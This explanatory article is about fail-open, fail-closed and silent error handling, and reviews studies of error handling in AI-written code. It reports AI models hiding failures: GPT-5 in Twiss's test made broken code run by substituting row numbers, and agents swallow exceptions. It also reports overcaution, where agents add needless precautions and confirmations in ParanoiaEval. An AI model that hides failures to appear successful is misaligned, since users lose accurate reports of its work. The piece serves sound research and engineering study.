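# Fail-open and fail-closed error handling in code written by AI models

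## What a program can do when something goes wrong

Error handling is the part of a program that deals with failures, such as a missing file, a database that does not respond, or a user typing a word where the program needs a number. Whoever writes the program decides in advance whether it should stop and report the failure, continue with a substitute, or discard the data involved and start again. Most runs never reach this code, so a poor choice can go unnoticed in a working product for years.

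Language models now write a great deal of new software, including its error handling. A code model is a language model that people use to write or change software. A coding agent is a code model that also runs commands, edits files and reacts to the results. When a code model writes a line that opens a file or queries a database, it also writes, or leaves out, code to handle a failure. Anyone who accepts the code without reading it closely accepts that error handling too. So it matters how models tend to handle errors, and whether their training pushes them toward hiding them.

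### Exceptions and handlers

An exception is a signal that an operation failed, and it stops the program unless some part of the program handles it. In an online shop, for example, the checkout page might call a function that adds up the basket, and that function might call another that looks up each price. If the lookup fails, it "throws" or "raises" an exception, an object that records the type of error and some of the program's state at that moment.

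Dev.java's Java tutorial *What Is an Exception?* explains that the system running the program then searches for a handler, a block of code written to deal with that type of exception. The search starts in the function where the error occurred and works back through its callers, in this case from the price lookup to the basket function and then to the checkout page. If none of these functions has a suitable handler, the thread of execution ends, and if that was the main thread, so does the whole program.

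Passing an error to the calling code is useful because the function where the error occurs often lacks the information needed to handle it. For example, the price lookup doesn't have the information to distinguish a customer who is about to pay from an employee browsing the catalogue, but the checkout code does.

A handler can be narrow or broad. In Python, `except ValueError` catches one kind of error, while `except Exception` is a broad catch, a handler that catches nearly every kind of exception, including those its author did not foresee. Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* advises programmers to name the exceptions they expect and let the rest propagate. It describes a common pattern for broad catches, which is to print or log the exception and then raise it again so that a caller can respond too. If the programmer returns an ordinary-looking result instead of raising the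 exception again, the result is a swallowed exception, one that the program catches and neither passes on nor reports to the caller or user. An exception logged only where developers can see it is still swallowed, because the caller receives a result that looks normal.

Some failures never become exceptions. In the language C, a failed request for memory returns a special empty value, and the programmer has to remember to check for it. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* notes that developers often skip the check because the failure is so rare. Java's compiler, by contrast, rejects code that neither catches nor declares certain errors, but it accepts a handler that catches the error and does nothing.

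### One unreadable price

Suppose the shop's function `get_price(item)` reads the price of a kettle from a table in a database, and one afternoon the read fails.

The function can let the exception propagate. The checkout page then shows the customer that the shop cannot complete the order, and the developers receive an error message that points to the failing line. The failure may stop only that order while the rest of the shop stays open. This is fail-fast behaviour, which means stopping visibly at the first sign of an unexpected state. In *If you're going to fail, do it fast*, Duffy (2014) describes it as making a program fail as quickly as possible once it has detected a bug. He says the idea is not new, though his team applied it with unusual rigour.

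The function can instead return the last price it read, 24.00, with a timestamp and a flag marking it as old. The checkout page can then show the customer "price as of 2 p.m., to be confirmed", or decline to sell at that price. This is disclosed degradation, which means continuing with reduced service and saying so. Google engineers recommend such designs in a 2020 book on secure and reliable systems. They consider a mobile app poorly designed if it shows nothing when it cannot reach its servers, even though it has stored data it could show. They also want systems to record how far they have degraded, whatever the cause, so that people can diagnose faults and judge the effect on users.

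A third version looks like this:

```python
def get_price(item):
    try:
        return read_from_price_table(item)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The 0 is a fallback value, a value returned in place of the real result when an operation fails. Because 0 is a valid number, the basket function adds it to the total and the kettle ships at no charge. The same 0 could mean that the item is free or that the database did not respond. Programmers can call this silent recovery, which means continuing after a failure without telling the caller or user that anything failed. Returning the stored 24.00 without the mark would also be silent recovery, though that price is more likely to be right.

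Finally, the function could delete the price table and create a new one. The next read would find a well-formed table, so the error would go away, but the shop would lose all its prices. This is destructive recovery, which means clearing an error by deleting existing data or systems and recreating them. If the original fault was a two-second network outage, the table was undamaged until the function deleted it. The step is destructive even if the program reports it. It is also harder to reverse than returning a zero price, which stops doing damage once somebody notices it, because the deleted prices can't be restored without a backup.

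### Failing open and failing closed

A program that checks something before allowing an action can fail open or fail closed if the check itself fails. Failing open means allowing the action, and failing closed means refusing it. Google's engineers give the example of an access list, the file that records who may use a system. If the list does not load, a system built for maximum availability defaults to "allow all", and one built for maximum security defaults to "deny all".

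MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes failing open, in which a product responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available to it, such as the weakest encryption or the most permissive access. According to MITRE, this usually happens because developers want the product to "fail functional" to reduce administration and support costs. One example is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine that should receive it. When an attacker overfills the switch's address table, some switches revert to broadcasting every message to every machine, which keeps the network working but lets the attacker read the traffic.

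Whether code fails open or closed depends on the question it answers, and the returned value alone does not settle the matter. Take two functions that consult a database of users, and suppose the database is down:

| Function | Handler returns `False` | Handler returns `True` |
|---|---|---|
| `is_allowed(user)` | "Not allowed": the user stays out, fail-closed | "Allowed": the user gets in, fail-open |
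| `is_blocked(user)` | "Not blocked": the user gets in, fail-open | "Blocked": the user stays out, fail-closed |

The line `return False` is cautious in only one of the two functions, although it looks cautious in both. A reviewer who sees the handler without the function's name cannot tell whether it fails open or closed. The outcome also depends on the caller. If `is_allowed` raises an exception and the caller has no handler, the guarded action never runs, so the system fails closed. If the caller catches the exception in a broad handler and then proceeds with the action, the system fails open.

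A program can fail closed without crashing. A sign-in page that cannot reach its database can report that it can't verify the account, suggest trying again in a minute, and keep serving users who have already signed in. Google's engineers similarly advise that an overloaded server return errors for the excess requests rather than crash, because a crash removes all of its capacity and shifts the load to other servers, which may then fail too. A crash can also make a system fail open. If a fraud filter crashes and the shop sends orders around it, those orders go through without a fraud check.

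The shop's zero price is mainly an example of silent recovery, because no check is involved. The program also fails open if its checkout skips payment for any basket that totals zero.

### When continuing is right

Stopping costs something too, and a simple comparison shows when it costs too much. Assume that an operation has already failed. Halting costs H, which might cover lost sales and an engineer's evening. If the program continues on a fallback, the fallback turns out wrong and goes unnoticed with probability p, and in that event it does damage D. The expected cost of continuing is then p times D, so continuing is cheaper when

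p × D < H.

Two invented cases show when a program should continue and when it should halt. In both, closing the checkout for an hour costs the shop 200. In the first, the shop sells at stored prices that are an hour old. The probability p that a price is wrong and nobody catches it is 0.1, and the resulting loss D is 500. The expected cost of continuing is 0.1 × 500 = 50, so the shop should carry on. In the second, the code returns 0 for every price and nothing reports the error, so p is 1. By the time the accounts reveal it, the shop has given away goods worth 5,000, twenty-five times the cost of halting. Continuing is cheaper than halting only while p is below 0.4 if D is 500, or below 0.04 if D is 5,000.

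The probability p combines the chance that the fallback is wrong with the chance that nobody notices. Marking a price as old reduces only the second. If the mark lets staff catch half of the wrong prices in the first case, p falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the expected cost from 50 to 25. The comparison is crude because it ignores the cost of errors that somebody notices. It also adds up costs that tend to fall on different people at different times. The person running the program feels H at once, while D may arrive months later in another department.

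D is also hard to guess beforehand, as Amazon found around 2001. Its website had begun to show shipping speeds for every product. Each web server read them from a cache, a local store of recent answers, and queried the supply-chain database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the queries from every server locked up the database. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages that lacked shipping speeds. Instead, the whole site went down, along with Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide, which relied on the same database. The fallback's answers were correct throughout, but the load it put on the database caused the outage.

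Amazon now says it almost never uses fallbacks. It prefers to make the main path more reliable, or to let the calling system handle the error, for instance by trying again. One reason is that failure-path tests, which cause a failure and check that the program responds correctly, are hard to make realistic. In this case, simulating the failure of one cache would not have exposed the problem, which appeared only when caches failed on many machines at once. When it can't avoid a fallback, Amazon runs it as often as possible in normal operation, so that its first real use is not in an emergency.

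### Earlier positions on failure

Engineers have argued over these choices for decades, in large part because they have different kinds of systems in mind and so assume different values of H, p and D.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is the classic security position that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Mistakes are then easier to notice, because a faulty rule tends to shut out somebody entitled to access, who complains. If the system instead granted access unless a rule forbade it, a faulty rule would tend to let in somebody who should have been kept out, and ordinary use might never reveal it.

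Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, doubts that the usual reading of this principle, that denying access is always safe, is still sufficient for connected devices, cars and planes. A brake that ignores the driver's command because it cannot verify its source has denied access, but few people would call the result safe. In the terms above, H can include lives. The vocabulary is also confusing, because Google's engineers call failing open "safe" and failing closed "secure", while the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults means denying access.

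In *Fail Fast*, Shore (2004) argued that programs should fail immediately and visibly, which he expected to reduce defects. He wrote that many people recommend software that works around errors automatically, but that such software ends up "failing in mysterious ways later on". A reader objected that failing fast can be tiresome, because if a settings file lacks several entries, the user discovers each one only after fixing the one before. In *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, Shore (2005) kept the strict checks but, where users edit the file themselves, proposed adding a scanner that reports every problem at once or, better, a tool that keeps the file consistent.

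The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* applies the same view to large systems built in layers. It argues that each layer should define clearly what counts as failure and then fail as often as it needs to. A function that copies a file between machines, for example, should not quietly keep retrying for an hour.

Stopping is a more attractive option if restarting is quick and safe. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposes a way to make it so. It argues that no one can build a system that never crashes, so every system needs to be able to survive a crash, and one that can has little reason to keep a separate shutdown procedure. In a crash-only system, components stop only by crashing and start only by running their recovery code. The recovery code therefore runs at every start, whereas in most software it runs rarely and developers find it hard to simulate the conditions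 that trigger it. In an informal comparison, a Red Hat Linux machine took 104 seconds to restart cleanly and 75 seconds to restart after a crash, and lost no important data either way.

Candea and Fox's scheme requires all important lasting data to be kept in dedicated stores, such as databases, which must themselves survive crashes. A restart discards a running process and its working memory but leaves the shop's price table intact, which distinguishes it from destructive recovery. If a component crashes in the middle of a request, the component waiting for it sends the request again, provided that repeating it does no harm. Otherwise the failure passes up the chain of callers until one can retry the request or the client has to be told. Their prototype completed 78% more requests under deliberately introduced faults than a version without these small restarts. They say the approach does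 not handle errors in the data itself, so restarting does not correct a wrong price in the store.

Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004) successfully tried the opposite policy in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*. They built a compiler for C, a language in which a faulty program can read or write memory outside the space set aside for it. The compiler adds checks that catch these accesses. The program then discards a bad write, or receives an invented value for a bad read, and keeps running. The invented values run through the small integers, with 0 and 1 most frequent, so that a loop waiting for a particular value is likely to receive it and end.

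Researchers tested five widely used programs with known memory errors. They compared the ordinary version of each program with one that stops at the first memory error and one that continues despite such errors. In the mail reader Pine, a message whose sender field triggered the error crashed the ordinary version and made the stopping version quit before the user could read any mail. The continuing version showed a shortened sender in the message list and the full one when the user opened the message. The stopping version of the mail server Sendmail could not run, because a memory error occurs every time Sendmail wakes to check for messages. Under a flood of hostile requests, the continuing version of the Apache web server handled legitimate traffic about 5.7 times as fast as the stopping version.

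Rinard and colleagues attribute this success to what they call short error propagation distances. A server handles requests one after another, and an error in one has little effect on later ones. They expected the method to work much less well for numerical programs, where one wrong value can spread through the whole computation. They also saw little use for it during development, when someone is available to fix the fault. A zero price is more like the numerical case, because it passes into the order total, the invoice and the accounts. The researchers' evidence is also narrow, because they picked programs already known to fail and judged long-term acceptability largely by using the software themselves.

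They write that hiding errors is one of the technique's main goals. Although the compiler can log errors, they warn that anything that softens the effect of errors also weakens the incentive to remove them. They call this the bystander effect and suggest banning the technique while developers are still writing the program.

### How code models are trained

Developers train code models with a mixture of three methods, each of which could shape the error handling that the models write. Training begins with imitation, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection that includes existing code. It picks up both careful and careless patterns from human programmers this way. Developers then train on human preference. People compare or rate the model's answers, often with the help of a second model that has learned to predict their ratings, and training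 favours the kinds of answer that people liked. The third method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For code, the reward often comes from automated tests, which run the model's program and compare its behaviour with what the test's author expected.

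## How AI-written code and human-written code handle errors

Models learn from code written by people, so how well people handle errors is the baseline for comparison. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five distributed data systems, including Cassandra and Hadoop's file system, all written by people years before code models came into use. They classed 48 of the failures as catastrophic because they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic cases, the software had explicitly signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. About a third of the 48 resulted from trivial mistakes, such as a handler that was empty or only wrote to a log.

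Broad catches are common in human-written code too. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, ran the same checking tools on functions from open-source projects and on versions that code models wrote from the same descriptions. PMD, a tool that checks Java code against a list of rules, flagged about 10,000 catches of generic exceptions in 221,795 human-written functions, or about one for every 22. Only four kinds of fault were more frequent in the human Java code.

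### Learning the habit by imitation

*Swallowed Exceptions*, an entry in an online catalogue of faults in AI-written code, traces the models' habit of silently ignoring errors to their training text. Beginners often ask on sites such as Stack Overflow how to stop a script from crashing on bad input. A common answer is to wrap the failing line in a `try` block and leave the handler empty. This stops the crash, so readers upvote the answer and tutorials repeat it. The training text contains far fewer examples of someone later replacing the empty handler with a specific one. The entry also argues that the pattern spreads within a session, because a model tends to continue the style of the text it is given. Both explanations are plausible, but the entry offers no measurements for either.

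A model that only imitates its training code can swallow exceptions about as often as that code does, or more often. Suppose that in some situation 40% of programmers swallow the exception, 35% pass it to the caller and 25% retry. A model that samples its answers in those proportions swallows the exception 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most likely option swallows it every time. A model that learned mostly from tutorials would also swallow more exceptions than mature projects do. So even if AI-written code swallows more exceptions than human code does, rewards for passing tests or pleasing users need not be the cause.

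The catalogue entry describes three AI-written Python projects where the pattern had become common. In hermes-agent, eight start-up routines catch every exception and ignore it. According to a comment in one of them, the agent's memory is optional and should not stop the agent from starting. That is reasonable if the user never set up a memory. But if the user did set one up and the settings file is corrupt, the agent also starts without its memory and gives no warning. Checking first whether the settings file exists would separate the two cases.

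The other two projects had far more swallowed exceptions. Marianne-ai-compose contained 125 in 49 files, despite a written project rule against silencing errors without explanation. Pollypm contained 1,066, including 278 in a single user interface file. Pollypm had enabled an automatic check that flags broad catches, but almost all of the 1,066 had annotations exempting them from it. It is unclear from the entry whether a person or a model added the annotations.

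These cases are hand-picked, and the entry gives no rate for comparable human projects. It mentions a batch of more than 40 reports of swallowed exceptions in Home Assistant, a home-automation project, most likely in code that community contributors wrote. It also notes that some swallowed exceptions are harmless, such as one raised when a program fails to close a file while shutting down.

### The AIRA scanner

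Determining whether AI-written code is worse than human-written code requires comparing similar files. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) made such a comparison for hidden failures. He suspects that training on human ratings teaches models to conceal failures, and he built a scanner to look for code that does so.

The scanner applies fixed rules, partly because a language model that he tried as a reviewer passed most of the code that the rules flagged. It parses Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files and searches for patterns in which a program continues after a failure without disclosing it. Of its 15 checks, 13 run automatically and two need a human reviewer. One check looks for handlers that catch exceptions broadly and neutralise them. Others look for:

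- code that reports success after a critical operation has failed
- fallbacks scattered through a program
- return values such as `None` that could mean either "nothing there" or "the lookup failed"
- start-up code that catches a failure and carries on
- background tasks that nothing supervises
- tests that cover success more than failure

Parris's example of the targeted code is a function that tries to save data, logs a warning if the save fails, and returns the status "ok" either way.

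Each finding has a severity: high for clear concealment of a failure, medium for risky ambiguity, and low for a fallback that may be acceptable in context. The severity depends mostly on which check fired, since 11 of the 13 automated checks only ever produced one level when Parris first used the scanner at scale. A high-severity finding therefore means that the code matches a pattern he considers serious, but the code may not have caused any harm, and he warns that not every flagged pattern is a defect.

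He first scanned six company systems from the environment where he had noticed the problem. The scanner produced 4,120 findings, 1,522 of them high-severity, in 1,643 files. Broad exception suppression was the most common kind, with 1,239 findings. The audit had no human-written files for comparison. One system supplied 85% of the findings. It had 1.12 high-severity findings per file, 2.7 times the rate of 0.42 for the other five combined, although all six had heavy AI assistance.

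A pilot then compared 300 AI-written files with 300 human-written ones, 100 in each language. The AI files came from merged pull requests, proposed changes that a project has accepted. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the collection Parris used, which holds 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. The human files came from projects last changed before January 2022.

The pilot recorded 0.267 high-severity findings per AI file and 0.203 per human file, but the difference was not robust. It came entirely from JavaScript. AI and human files were level in Python, and human files did worse in TypeScript. One TypeScript file accounted for 22 of the 61 high-severity findings in the human sample, and excluding it would raise the overall AI-to-human ratio from 1.3 to about 2.0. Across all severities, the human files had more findings than the AI files, 279 compared with 252.

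Parris therefore built a new sample of human-written code for his main comparison. He collected files from GitHub pull requests, excluded those with signs of AI use, and matched 955 of them to 955 AI files by language and size. This time the AI files had more high-severity findings in all three languages.

| High-severity findings per file | Pilot: AI | Pilot: human | Matched: AI | Matched: human |
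|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| All files | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.435 | 0.242 |

The overall ratio in the matched comparison is 1.80, but most individual checks show little or no gap. AI files failed the exception-handling check 263 times and human files 185 times. The counts were nearly equal for fallbacks (33 AI, 35 human) and ambiguous return values (30 AI, 32 human). Human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks (80 AI, 96 human). AI files did worse on safeguards that a program relaxes outside its live environment (23 AI, 13 human), though these numbers are small.

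This pattern is evidence that the scanner doesn't just flag everything a model writes. It also limits the finding to how AI-written code catches exceptions. The similar fallback counts are harder to interpret, because the scanner may count a handler that catches everything and returns 0 under exception handling rather than as a fallback.

### How far to trust the AIRA result

Parris reports no confidence intervals for the matched comparison, but a rough one is possible for exception handling if each of the 263 AI failures and 185 human failures represents one file. That is probably the case, because the AI files had 65 low-severity findings but only 33 fallback failures, and only the fallback check produced low-severity findings in the company audit. The difference makes sense if a file with several findings counts as one failure. If so, 27.5% of AI files and 19.4% of human files failed the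 exception-handling check, a difference of about 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would be about 4 to 12 points if the files were independent.

Files from the same repository (a project's store of code) tend to resemble each other, though, and this widens the interval. The 955 AI files came from 135 repositories, or about seven files each, and the human files from 279, or 3.4 each. Parris describes a limit of four files per repository, which can only have applied to the human files. With n files per repository and a correlation r between files from the same one, the variance grows by a factor of

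1 + (n − 1) × r.

If r is 0.2, the interval becomes roughly 3 to 13 points, and uneven numbers of files per repository would widen it further. The difference in exception handling probably isn't due to chance. The ratio of 1.80 is less reliable because one file can contribute more than twenty findings, as the pilot showed.

In Python, the human rate barely changed between the two comparisons, from 0.12 to 0.129, while the AI rate rose from 0.11 to 0.293. Parris credits the better human sample with clearing up the pilot's mixed results, but the Python gap appeared because a different selection of AI files, also from the AIDev collection, scored much higher. The result therefore depends heavily on which repositories are sampled, which is another reason for caution.

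Parris matched the files by language and size, but not by project type, framework or role in the system. A file that makes network requests has more occasions to catch exceptions than one that does arithmetic, and people may well give agents more of one kind of work than the other. A file from an agent's pull request can also contain older code that people wrote. Some of the human files may include unlabelled AI-written code, which would make the true difference larger than the measured one.

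Parris, the study's sole author, tested his own hypothesis with a scanner he designed around it, and he gives no hand-checked figure for how often its findings are real faults. The code also comes from older agents, because Li, Zhang and Hassan stopped collecting data on 1 August 2025, more than a year before the current generation of models. AIRA is reasonable evidence that files from the agents of mid-2025 contained more suppressed exceptions than human files of similar size, but it is weak evidence of how many more, and it doesn't test any explanation for the difference.

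### Missing checks

A program can also mishandle errors by leaving out the check that would have prevented them. Li, He and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, using 230 Java functions from the CoderEval benchmark, which draws them from open-source projects. Four code models each wrote all 230 functions from a description and some surrounding code, and 651 of the 920 resulting snippets compiled. On average, 43.1% of the compiled snippets were less robust than the human original, 42.9% were equally robust and 14.1% were more robust.

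The measure behind these figures is cruder than the word "robust" suggests. It rests on counts of the elementary conditions in a function's `if` statements and loops, such as `x > 5`. If A is the set of conditions in the model's version and B the set in the human version, the index is

(|A ∩ B| + |A \ B|) / |B| − 1.

The bracket adds the conditions that both versions share to those that only the model wrote. The sum is |A|, the number of conditions in the model's version, so the index reduces to |A| / |B| − 1, where |B| is the number in the human version. A model's snippet with one condition scores −0.5 against a human version with two. If it had two irrelevant conditions, it would score 0 and count as equally robust. The 43.1% figure is therefore the share of snippets with fewer conditions than the human version, regardless of what those conditions do.

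Li and colleagues also manually reviewed 400 snippets that had scored below zero and sorted their faults. About 90% were missing conditions, most commonly a check for null, the value Java uses for "no object". For about 70% of the faults, the fix belonged in the first line of the function, where a careful programmer checks the inputs. Missing `try`/`catch` blocks were rare. Both the models and the human programmers used such blocks in about 3% of snippets, too few to show whether the models catch exceptions too broadly.

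Li and colleagues also examined the probabilities the models gave to each possible next word where a check was missing. In 69% of these cases, `if` ranked among the top three. The models always chose the most likely word, so they often omitted a check even though it was a strong alternative. The same effect occurs in the invented example of the 40% of programmers, where always choosing the most common pattern eliminates the others.

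When Li and colleagues made the model more likely to generate `if`, or had it insert a check afterwards, the share of less robust snippets fell by 20%. The robustness measure counts conditions, so adding checks improves it almost automatically. One model ended up with 5.65 conditions per snippet, compared with 2.03 in the human code, and the effect on how many snippets passed their tests was inconsistent. The four models date from 2024 and are small, with at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models did better in the study, so the 43.1% figure probably overstates the gap for current models.

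At first sight these results conflict with AIRA, because one study finds too little protective code and the other finds too much catching. But a single function can have both faults:

```python
def average_rating(product):
    try:
        reviews = load_reviews(product)
        return sum(r.stars for r in reviews) / len(reviews)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

A new product has no reviews, so the last line of the `try` block divides by zero and raises an exception. A careful author would check for an empty list and return a value that means "no ratings yet". This code has no such check, so the broad catch handles the exception and the shop displays the new product with a rating of 0 stars. The shop also displays 0 stars if the database is down, or if somebody misspells `stars` in a later edit.

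AIRA's exception-handling check targets code like the `except Exception` line, while Li and colleagues would count a missing condition. Deleting only the handler would make the page fail for every new product, and adding only the check would still let a database failure look like a bad rating. A broad catch saves its author from listing what could go wrong, so it would not be surprising if code with few specific checks had many broad catches.

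Other studies of code that models write on request also find missing checks, but most don't compare it with human-written code. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) analysed 86,726 samples from seven models and found that the code often omits basic input validation. It included only samples that had failed to compile or run, so it gives no overall rate. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) gave three models the same 150 prompts for scripts about safety on construction sites. Basic error handling appeared in 3.3% of the scripts from GPT-4o-Mini, 21.3% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.3% of those from Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a result for one model may not apply to another. GPT-4o-Mini's scripts ran 94.7% of the time, so testing only whether they ran would not have revealed the missing error handling.

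Improta and colleagues compared AI-written code with human code, though they used older models. The AI-written functions were roughly half as long as the human ones. They suggest that the models left out error handling, edge cases and input validation, but they infer this mainly from the difference in length. In Java, catching generic exceptions was among the five most common faults in the human code but not in any model's code. GPT-3.5's code therefore had at most about 7,000 such catches, against 10,000 in the human code. GPT-3.5's functions were also about a third shorter than the human ones, so it may have caught generic exceptions just as often per line.

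Their results for other languages are also mixed. In Python, one tool reported 13,157 cases of improper checks for unusual conditions in the human code, and between 528 and 8,214 in each model's code. In C, DeepSeek-Coder left 17,010 return values unchecked for errors, and its total for faulty or missing checks was three to five times that of the human authors or either of the other two models.

AI-written code can also force the code that calls it to catch exceptions broadly. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that models often throw a generic exception in Java where a specific one would be more useful. This was among the most frequent problems for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B. If a function declares only that it may throw an `Exception`, its callers can't tell which failures to expect, so they have to catch every exception or pass it on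 to their own callers. The paper suggests that choosing a specific exception requires knowledge of the whole application, which a model writing one function may not have.

### Comparisons in real projects

The main problem with Parris's matching is that his AI files and human files may come from different kinds of project. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this by comparing code within the same repository. They identified AI-written code from developers' comments, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and paired each piece with code of similar size in the same language, written before the first marked use of AI in that repository. CodeQL, a tool that searches for known kinds of weakness, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code.

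Two kinds of alert about exception handling, however, made up a larger share of the total for AI code than for human code. MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses lists them separately, as exceptions that nothing catches and errors that a program detects and then ignores. The AI code did not necessarily have more of these faults per line, because it had fewer alerts overall. Its share would have to be more than 35% larger than the human share for its rate per line to be higher.

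The sample also contains only code that developers chose to keep and label, and they may have corrected it first. Mao and colleagues found only small structural differences between the two groups, and they suggest such revision as one explanation. Their results are difficult to compare with those of Parris because agents' pull requests may reach a project with less human editing than a function copied from ChatGPT.

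Broad catches are the most common problem in the largest of these collections. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits, or saved changes, by five AI coding assistants and recorded the problems that appeared on the changed lines. Broad catches occurred 41,374 times and made up 14.9% of the problems in Python code. In one case, Claude Code edited ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, and wrapped the code that loads a data file in a handler that catches every error and does nothing. The project fixed it within hours.

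The numbers are large because the sample is large, and the study includes no human commits for comparison. The rule also flags broad catches in general, including handlers that show the user an error message. Across the whole class of maintenance problems that includes broad catches, the assistants introduced 432,748 problems and fixed 439,817 existing ones. Liu and colleagues show that broad catches are a typical fault of AI-written Python, but not whether the projects ended up with more of them than people would have written.

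A comparison by CodeRabbit, which sells code-review tools, is harder to use because its figure on error handling is too ambiguous to support either side. The company scanned 470 GitHub repositories and concluded that AI created 1.7 times as many bugs as people did. It reported the results in *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, an article it wrote and sponsored on Stack Overflow. The article states that AI pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors and exceptions". Taken literally, this contradicts the research on missing checks, but the sentence appears in a list of alarming faults, where a reader would expect to learn that AI code checks less or handles errors worse.

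The newest evidence suggests that current agents also protect against failures that cannot happen. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) tested eight models on pairs of programming tasks that differ in a single fact. For instance, the repository in one version of a task might show that a program makes its calls one at a time, so two calls can never write to the same file at once and a guard against simultaneous writes is unnecessary. In the other version, that fact is missing or reversed, and the guard may be sensible. Even when the deciding fact was available, agents took an unnecessary precaution in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model and the software around it. Models that completed more of the tasks were not reliably better at avoiding unnecessary precautions.

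The precautions include guards and fallbacks in the code, but also backups, repeated tests and requests for confirmation, so the percentages don't measure how often the code contains unnecessary error handling. An unnecessary handler that catches errors broadly can still do damage, because it never runs while the code around it is correct but hides the bug if a later edit introduces one.

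## What models do when faced with a failure they cannot fix

Scans of finished files count swallowed exceptions but rarely show what the model was asked to do when it wrote them. An experiment can set both the request and the fault in advance. The most useful faults here are ones that no code change can fix, such as missing data or a password that nobody supplied. The model can then either say that it can't fix the problem or write code that runs without fixing it.

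### A column that does not exist

Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that makes risk models for lenders, tried this with a two-line program. He described the results in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2026, under the title *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*. The program uses pandas, a Python library for working with tables:

```python
df = pd.read_csv('data.csv')
df['new_column'] = df['index_value'] + 1
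```

The first line loads a file into a table called `df`. The second adds 1 to every entry in the column `index_value` and stores the results in a new column. But the file has no `index_value` column, so pandas raises an exception and the program stops. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for the completed, fixed code without commentary.

Twiss points out that the task is impossible because the fault is in the data. He thought the best answer was a refusal, and the second best was code that would help him find the problem.

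He judged all ten of GPT-4's answers useful. In three of them, GPT-4 ignored the ban on commentary and explained that the column was probably missing from the data. In most of the others it added code for the missing column, which either raised an error or left a message in place of the result. GPT-4.1 usually printed a list of the columns that the table did contain, with a comment suggesting that the user check it. GPT-5 made the program run by using each row's position in the table instead of the missing column:

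```python
df['new_column'] = df.index + 1
```

Pandas numbers rows from 0, so this line produces 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever the file contains. Suppose the missing column should have held a price index, a figure that tracks how prices change over time. With three invented values, the results would be:

| Row | Missing `index_value` | Correct `new_column` | GPT-5's `new_column` |
|---|---|---|---|
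| 0 | 104.2 | 105.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 103.8 | 104.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 105.1 | 106.1 | 3 |

The program now finishes normally, and the new column has the right length and contains numbers. This is silent recovery. It is worse in one respect than a handler that returns a fallback value only when the read fails, because GPT-5's line uses row numbers on every run, even if somebody later restores the missing column.

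Twiss also tried Anthropic's Claude models and reported a similar but less consistent trend, in which the newer ones sometimes solved the problem and sometimes hid it. He attributes the trend to models being trained on whether users accepted their code, but his experiment could not test this explanation.

### Weaknesses of the test

GPT-5 made this substitution in all ten trials, which is fairly strong evidence about this one prompt. A standard 95% confidence interval puts its true rate at 69% or higher. But all ten trials used the same program and column name, so they don't show how often GPT-5 would do something similar elsewhere.

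The column name is also ambiguous. Every pandas table has an index, which by default is the row number, so `index_value` could refer to it. GPT-5 may have guessed wrongly at what the user meant, which is a different fault from covering up an error. A missing column called `customer_age` would have separated the two explanations, because that name could not reasonably refer to the row number. But a programmer who wanted the row number could have used `df.index`. Even if GPT-5's interpretation was reasonable, the user needed to know that it was a guess.

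The ban on commentary made that harder. Three of the GPT-4 answers that Twiss praised broke his own instruction, so a model that follows instructions more closely would do worse on this test even if it were no more inclined to hide errors. Still, an honest answer was possible in code alone:

```python
if 'index_value' not in df.columns:
    raise KeyError("data.csv has no column 'index_value'")
```

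The original program already did almost the same thing, since pandas names the missing column when it stops. Returning it unchanged would therefore have been safer than GPT-5's repair, although few people who ask for a fix would be satisfied with that.

Twiss graded the answers himself, and some of the GPT-4 answers he counted as useful also let the program continue after printing or storing a message. A stricter grader might have failed those answers, since nobody may read the message if the script runs overnight. GPT-5 would still do worse, because its repair leaves no trace of the fault in the output, while a column of error text is likely to be noticed or to break the next calculation.

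The models in Twiss's test could not open `data.csv`. Many programmers now use coding agents, which could list the file's columns and discover that none of them fits. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on models released in 2026. Twiss found a clear example of a model hiding a failure it could not fix, but one task can't show how common the behaviour was in 2025 or whether it persists.

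### Apps that keep the error from the user

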